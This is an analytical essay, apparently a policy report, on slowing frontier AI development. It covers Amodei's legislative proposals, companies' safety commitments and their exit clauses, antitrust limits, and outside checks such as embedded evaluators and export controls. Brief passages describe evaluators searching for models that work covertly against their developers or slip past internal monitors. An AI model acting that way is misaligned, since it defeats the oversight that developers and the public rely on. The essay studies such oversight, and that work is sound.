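Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the five things he wants from legislation:

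- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- independent evaluators inside the companies
- a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model can help develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

Anthropic has started on some of this alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, and that no security incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period during which staff may not use a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one.

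By Amodei's own estimates, a six-week delay might use up half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its nearest American rival. He also thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. The proposed legal waiting period would be more demanding. A company that trained three frontier models a year would have to keep its newest one out of such research for between half and three-quarters of the time, though people and older models could continue the work.

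In late November, thezvi reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the figure as a way to measure the pace of AI development. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a product. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely options. Developers could, for instance, agree to reduce perplexity by no more than a set amount each year.

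The large advantage of perplexity is that a company can report it before releasing a model or even deciding whether to. That would shorten the period in which a rival could secretly get ahead. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches agents to complete long tasks, so a company could respect a limit on perplexity and still build a much more dangerous agent. Companies also divide text into different units, so they would need to agree on a common test before comparing figures. And if Armstrong and colleagues are right, telling a leader exactly how close its rivals are could make it less careful.

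### Why others object

Karpf objects that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when he made his proposal, and a general slowdown can protect whoever is in front. The two-company game leaves out this problem because it gives both companies the same payoffs. If joint restraint were worth only 5 to a company in second place, and open competition were worth 6, that company would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a related argument in the Freedom Bunker article: established companies, which can afford many lawyers, would end up writing the rules, and nobody would restrain the officials in charge of those rules.

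Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's own delay as an example. The example supports his view if a bad release would harm each company enough to make it hold back on its own. It doesn't support his view for harms that fall mostly on other people, because a company has less reason to wait in those cases.

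President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, although his administration had by then suspended two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. David Sacks had objected to those restrictions in June because of the race with China, and Axios noted that American companies could be slowed while Chinese ones were not. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that competition between developers had helped drive AI's rapid progress.

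China is the most serious practical difficulty for any American agreement, because an American law can't directly slow a Chinese company. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Common Dreams quotes him as calling a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His proposal relies on the United States being far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. That works once or twice, but a country six months ahead can't slow down by six weeks every year unless its rival slows down too.

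The objection also assumes that China would advance at the same speed whatever American companies did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains. Chinese developers also learn from American models, sometimes by training on those models' answers, so slower American progress might slow them somewhat, though nobody knows by how much. If they rely mainly on their own research, American restraint would let them catch up.

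Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

### Agreements and competition law

Companies that agree to delay products may break the law, even if they do it for safety. Askell and colleagues note that antitrust law is meant to stop collusion that harms consumers, such as price fixing. An agreement to withhold models would also reduce what customers can buy. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling to excuse them on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it rejected the association's claim that its ban on competitive bids protected the public from dangerous work.

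European law has similar limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier than they might have been, whereas a delay to a dangerous AI model would be meant to protect people. A court might treat the two differently, but none seems to have ruled on an agreement to delay an AI model.

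Companies have safer options than agreeing with each other to hold back. Each can announce on its own that it will hold back, and its rivals can legally do the same as long as they don't coordinate. American companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Acting separately carries the least legal risk, but it leaves the assurance problem unsolved because no company can get a promise from the others.

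A legal requirement to wait would avoid this, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. A fine for breaking the rule would work like the penalty in the two-company game. Government backing also seems to help when an industry supervises itself. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's joint inspection body with a similar scheme for chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear one more successful, perhaps because a federal regulator can monitor it and punish companies that break the rules.

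## What makes a promise to hold back credible?

A company that can't safely make a deal with its rivals can still promise on its own to hold back. Rivals, customers and governments then have to judge whether it will keep that promise. AI developers have published such promises since at least 2018, and have usually kept the power to rewrite them. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's newest statement of principles omits its earlier promise to step aside for a safer rival.

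### Why a sincere promise may fail

A company usually promises restraint before it has anything dangerous to sell. It gives up little by promising then, and the promise may help it recruit worried researchers or reassure officials. A few years later, when the company has a finished model, customers who would pay for it and a rival about to launch something similar, it may break the promise even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

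Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking a promise today would earn a company $1 billion and cost it $5 billion in lost trust, departing staff and other trouble. The company will keep the promise. But if the gain grows by 45% a quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026, it will exceed $5 billion after 13 months. Doubling the cost to $10 billion would add less than six months. Any fixed penalty has this weakness in a fast-growing business. A penalty that grew with the company's revenue would deter a breach for longer.

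A company may also come to think that keeping its promise would do harm, for instance because a less careful rival would take the lead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has honestly changed its mind or talked itself into a profitable conclusion, and the people making the decision may not know either.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom to back out, because others will then believe them. One of his examples is a company's right to be sued. Few people would lend a company money or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it. An AI developer that wanted to bind itself this way would have to give somebody else the power to stop a release, or to punish the company for one.

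### Four kinds of costly signal

A company that won't bind itself can still show that it is sincere by taking a step that an insincere company would lose too much by taking. Governments also have trouble convincing each other that they are sincere. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, notes that bad outcomes, including war, can arise when nobody can send a credible signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this research to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it doesn't follow through.

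A company ties its hands by making a public commitment, for instance to test its models before release. The commitment harms the company only if it breaks its word. Sunk costs, by contrast, are the same whatever the company does later. CSET's examples include large investments in test facilities. These investments suggest that a developer takes testing seriously, but they don't discourage a reckless release later, because the money has already been spent.

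Installment costs fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to let outsiders keep verifying what it does. Keeping a finished model off the market is an installment cost, because the company loses sales every week. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can earn them back through later actions. CSET's example is investing in models whose workings people can interpret. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are similar, because they took work to build but let the company sell a model it would otherwise have withheld.

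Installment costs are the most informative evidence of restraint because the company must repeatedly choose to keep paying them. But it can stop at any time, so they are better evidence of what it has done over the past few months than of what it will do next year. A public commitment is evidence about next year if enough people would punish the company for breaking it.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

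In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

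To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to stop competing, which is much harder than holding back one model. But nearly every term in the promise calls for a judgement, and OpenAI didn't say who would make it. The company could decide that a rival did not share its values, or that the rival's chance of success was 45%, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). The company now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could involve a pause, but OpenAI doesn't commit to one. It also promised to be open about when and how its principles might change.

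However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have cancelled the old promise. The Charter was still on its website in June, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise is in force. This kind of uncertainty lets a company gradually abandon a promise without publicly breaking it.

Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. This is weak evidence about any particular release, because mission statements don't determine which models go on sale. But it suggests that OpenAI's older wording is a poor guide to what the company will later consider binding.

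### The Seoul commitment and OpenAI's competitor clause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and it could raise a threshold that became inconvenient.

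The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level of capability in a dangerous area. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

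The competitor clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It may then lower its own requirements in that area only if three conditions hold:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

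Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a shorter version, which says only that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. The full version is stricter, and the duty to announce any change is particularly useful. But the third condition compares OpenAI with its least careful rival. If that rival's safeguards scored 20 out of 100, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 21 and still meet the condition. The first condition should prevent this, but it gets easier to meet as rivals get worse, because a dangerous product already on the market leaves less risk for OpenAI to add.

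Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decision without the competitor clause. When the advisory group judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't promise a special announcement when that consideration decides the outcome. An outsider who waits for OpenAI to invoke the clause could therefore miss a decision made for much the same reasons.

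OpenAI's framework has nevertheless constrained the company, requiring the slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. In May of that year, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. Williams and Freund compare versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, and describe the original policy's exception as narrow. Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

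Anthropic widened this into a competitor clause in version 2.0 (October 2024). The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

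Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models were probably impossible for a single company to put in place. The research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

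Anthropic argued more broadly that a careful developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

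By July the policy had reached version 3.4. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
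- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must delay until it matches their precautions.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival. This is the most likely situation, because the leading American developers are so close together, and the one in which a company is most tempted to cut corners.

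The definition of "highly capable" limits the promises further. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, by the company's own measure, so it was probably well short of the first test. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if other factors slowed progress enough to keep its pace steady, however much AI was speeding up the work.

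Version 3.4 allows but does not require Anthropic to hold back in other circumstances, though the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview was voluntary in this sense.

### What the change did to the promise

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was also conditional, because of the competitor clause. Under it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

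A company's default matters a great deal when it can't see what its rivals are doing. Suppose two companies would both prefer joint restraint. If each holds back until it learns that the other has gone ahead, both hold back. But if each goes ahead unless it has strong evidence that the other is holding back, both go ahead, even though they still prefer joint restraint. Anthropic's old rule would have produced joint restraint only if rivals had adopted something like it, and Anthropic had little reason to think they would.

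Critics care as much about the broken trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made it harder to trust and coordinate with Anthropic, and harder for developers and governments to trust and coordinate with each other. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it would hold even when the company was tempted to break it.

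Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to coordinate by 2026. He said the new commitments still carried some weight and outsiders could verify more of them. As thezvi concedes, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Anyone who had read the exit clauses had less reason to be surprised, so the critics' complaint is strongest against the employees who described the policy as firmer than its text.

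Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but became more favourable. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also began to publish regular Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and give its reasons for going ahead, and it published a list of safety goals that it will grade itself against. The two researchers prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that a report of high risk will never alarm people as much as a pause would.

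In April thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period at real cost. The closest Anthropic has come is a delay to pretraining of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced in November. The delay was voluntary and the company called it expensive, which counts in its favour. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic kept its existing models on sale. As thezvi read the October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only together with the industry. The November delay went somewhat further than that.

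### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The best-known test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made promises to the White House in 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. A company got a point for a question if its own publications through 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

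The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. A company could also score too well, because the researchers relied on what companies published about themselves. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system.

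A more basic limit on using the study to judge promises to hold back is that none of the eight commitments required a company to give up a sale. A developer can publish a safety report or run a bug bounty at little cost to its business, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of what it would do when keeping a promise became expensive.

Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. In the same update, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. A company can therefore respond to failing to meet a rule by relaxing it, though Anthropic's argument may well be right, and a company that hid its lapses would deserve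 less trust.

Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. The company must also show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance. The new minimum is just under 4% of its workforce of about 5,300, but that is still quite a few people who could notice a misleading public version.

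### Whether withholding is marketing

Critics said in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and sceptics can say the same of Mythos Preview. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, calls such restrictions "great marketing" for the developers, because the product becomes the technology that a government thought nobody should have. But the government ordered one of those delays and requested the other, and both companies objected. Since a delay can bring good publicity even when the developer didn't want it, the publicity alone is poor evidence of a motive.

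Another suspicion is that a company calls a model dangerous because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone. This can't explain GPT-2, because OpenAI withheld weights that other people would have run on their own machines. The suspicion is more plausible for Mythos Preview, which ran on hosted servers.

Some observations fit all these motives, and others would help to separate them.

| Observation | If the motive is safety | If the motive is publicity | If chips are scarce |
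|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces that a model is too dangerous to sell | Likely | Likely | Possible, as an excuse |
| Independent testers confirm the dangerous ability | Likely | Possible, since true claims also advertise | Possible |
| The company gives up large sales for months | Likely while the danger lasts | Unlikely | It could not have served those customers anyway |
| The company publishes a release condition, fails it and waits | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, since the date would depend on new chips |
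| A safer version goes on sale but the dangerous features stay restricted | Likely | Possible | Unlikely, since both versions need similar computing power |

An observer can use such a table to update a first guess. Suppose someone thinks safety and publicity are equally likely motives. The announcement fits both equally well, so the odds stay even. Suppose the company then gives up large sales for six months. If the observer thinks a sincere company would do this half the time and one seeking publicity would do it a tenth of the time, the odds become five to one in favour of safety.

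The GPT-2 case offers little evidence of how credible OpenAI's restraint was. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so the delay cost it almost no revenue, and it had set no measurable condition for release. The company did spend nine months studying the model with outside partners, and it published results that suggested the danger was modest. It would hardly have needed to do this if it wanted only publicity, but it may have wanted both attention and knowledge.

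The evidence of a safety motive is better for Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, which refutes the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. The strongest evidence for a safety motive came in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but continued to restrict the less filtered Mythos 5. A chip shortage would not explain that difference, because both versions use about the same computing power to answer a customer's request.

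However, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it withheld Mythos Preview, so the visible financial cost was small. Anthropic had also said only that it needed better safeguards, and didn't specify in advance how good they had to be. Safety was probably a real reason for the decision, but the case doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back if doing so hurt its business.

### A checklist for judging a promise

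An outsider can judge a promise to hold back by asking six questions. What exactly is the condition for release? Who decides whether the company has met it? What exit clauses does the promise contain? What would the company lose by breaking it? Would anyone notice a breach? How has the company behaved when an earlier promise became inconvenient? A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another, since even a precise condition does little to bind a company that can rewrite it the day before a launch.

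The table applies these questions to the three developers' main promises, excluding any legal penalties. Safe Superintelligence Inc. claims that its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure, but its published pledge doesn't specify who would judge safety or what test they would use.

| Question | Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Its first product must be a safe superintelligence, which it doesn't define | It must contain catastrophic risk from a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or match careful rivals | It must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development of a Critical one |
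| Who decides | Unstated | A Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases; the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, after advice from an internal group |
| Exit clauses | None in writing, but Sutskever has said the plan may change | The first promise ends with the lead, and neither covers a close race with a careless rival | A competitor clause with three conditions |
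| Cost of breach | Reputation and perhaps staff; some investors might welcome a product | Reputation, and the trust of staff who joined because of safety | Reputation, and pressure from staff and officials |
| Visibility of breach | High for a public launch, low for private access | Medium, because of Risk Reports and staff access, though Anthropic judges its own lead | Medium, because it must announce any use of the clause, though it also weighs rivals' models in ordinary reviews |
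| Past conduct | Apparently no release in about two and a half years | Dropped its promise to pause, but withheld Mythos Preview when its policy did not require it | Followed its framework by delaying GPT-6 Astra, but left its promise to step aside out of its 2026 principles |

Each company could make its promise more believable without giving up much. Safe Superintelligence Inc. could define its goal and name an outside judge. Anthropic could say in advance what evidence would count as a clear lead, and OpenAI could disclose every decision in which a rival's weaker safeguards affected its own. All three could also agree that any weakening of a promise would take effect only after six months, so that nobody could change the rules for a model already waiting for release.

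## What can outsiders check, and what can the law enforce?

Anyone can see when a company breaks a promise not to sell a model, because the model goes on sale. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a company is still withholding a model for the reason it gave, or how its staff are using it in the meantime. To judge this, they would need to know that the model exists, what it can do, who uses it, and why the company withheld or released it.

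Until 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research, outsiders mostly had to guess which unreleased models existed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR listed three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October. METR also identified one from 2022.

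Counting these internal models changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could treat Mythos Preview as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. When METR included the internal models, it estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

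### Where the information comes from

Outsiders have five main sources of information about withheld models. None of the people who check them can block a release.

| Source | What it mainly shows | Who chooses the checker | Whether the checker can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | What a model can do, and the company's reasons for going ahead | The company, if it invites one at all | The company publishes its own account |
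| Government testing institutes | What a model can do | The government, but the developer decides whether to hand over the model | Yes, subject to what they agree with the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Which models exist, how staff use them, and the evidence behind decisions | The company | Usually, after the company has removed confidential material |
| Whistleblowers | Facts the company has left out | Nobody; an employee decides to speak | The law mainly protects reports to officials |
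| Securities filings | Whatever matters to investors, such as a costly delay | The company writes them, and regulators may review them | Yes, but nobody tests the models |

A company decides how much to disclose in its own system cards and risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a rare outside check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public document "overall understates" how much the work was speeding up.

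Government testers don't depend on the developer for their jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, have both published results that developers might have preferred to present differently. But they rely on developers to share models voluntarily, and neither can forbid a launch, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has export powers.

Tests just before release also miss accidents that happen earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A tester who can only send questions to the model can't check such procedures.

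### What the embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By December both companies had started doing this, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had received this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without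 revealing the removed material.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is setting up. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A reader who learns that "an independent evaluator" has reviewed a model therefore also needs to know the evaluator's tier.

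Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. They are right to worry, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it angered Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models.

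METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic had arranged the study before the September pledge and regards the two as separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

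Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, and withholding the details also protects Anthropic's business. Readers must still take much of the report on trust, but they are trusting METR rather than the company that sells the models.

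The study is also relevant to Anthropic's promise to delay in some circumstances if it has a "highly capable" model. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI probably caused most of the increase, which is close to one of the policy's two tests for such a model. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, as she read it, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That alone wouldn't oblige Anthropic to wait, because the promise also depends on what its rivals have. But without METR's access, outsiders would have had little more than Anthropic's own figures for judging whether it had crossed the threshold.

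OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, tests and internal use among the things it will examine.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
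- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's terms at OpenAI are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, decides on their requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

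Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If it found a serious fault in one, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

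In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged. The published terms support Mowshowitz's criticism. OpenAI has described the arrangement as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the company may still fulfill the pledge. The pilots have not yet influenced a major release. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale the day after it announced the pilots, before Transluce had begun.

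### Employees and shareholders

Employees can reveal things that evaluators didn't think to ask about, but doing so puts their jobs at some risk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, embedded evaluation would be less useful even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

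California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators among the people who may receive these reports. An engineer who noticed something alarming but whose job didn't involve safety might also not be covered, though general employment laws could still help.

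Securities law gives outsiders another way to check Anthropic's claims about itself, now that the company is on the stock market. Anthropic must publish regular accounts, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important. A false claim that it was withholding a model could be grounds for a lawsuit if the truth would have affected the share price. But the law protects investors, so a risk that falls entirely on other people may never appear in a filing. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc. had not listed their shares by December and file no such accounts.

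### Duties to report and powers to stop

A law can require a developer to tell officials about a model, or it can let officials keep the model off the market. Most of the recent American rules only require or invite disclosure. When the US government stopped a model in 2026, it used export law.

The main federal document is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities. Outsiders therefore can't check where the threshold lies, and a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

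Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". A limited preview would follow, and general availability might come weeks later. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a preview as long as the one for Mythos Preview would take 93 days to reach the public. The government can also help choose the trusted partners.

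Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence for new models. It leaves officials' powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, the letter from Howard Lutnick that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a federal licence before "foreign persons" could use them. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a trade law could apply to people in Anthropic's offices.

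Some experts doubted that the letter was lawful. One difficulty is that customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not the model, and the department has in the past treated remote access to software as a service, not an export. No court seems to have settled the point before the department lifted the controls. The power is also not well suited to stopping a dangerous product. It applied only to foreigners, so a company that could check its users' nationality might have kept selling the same model to Americans.

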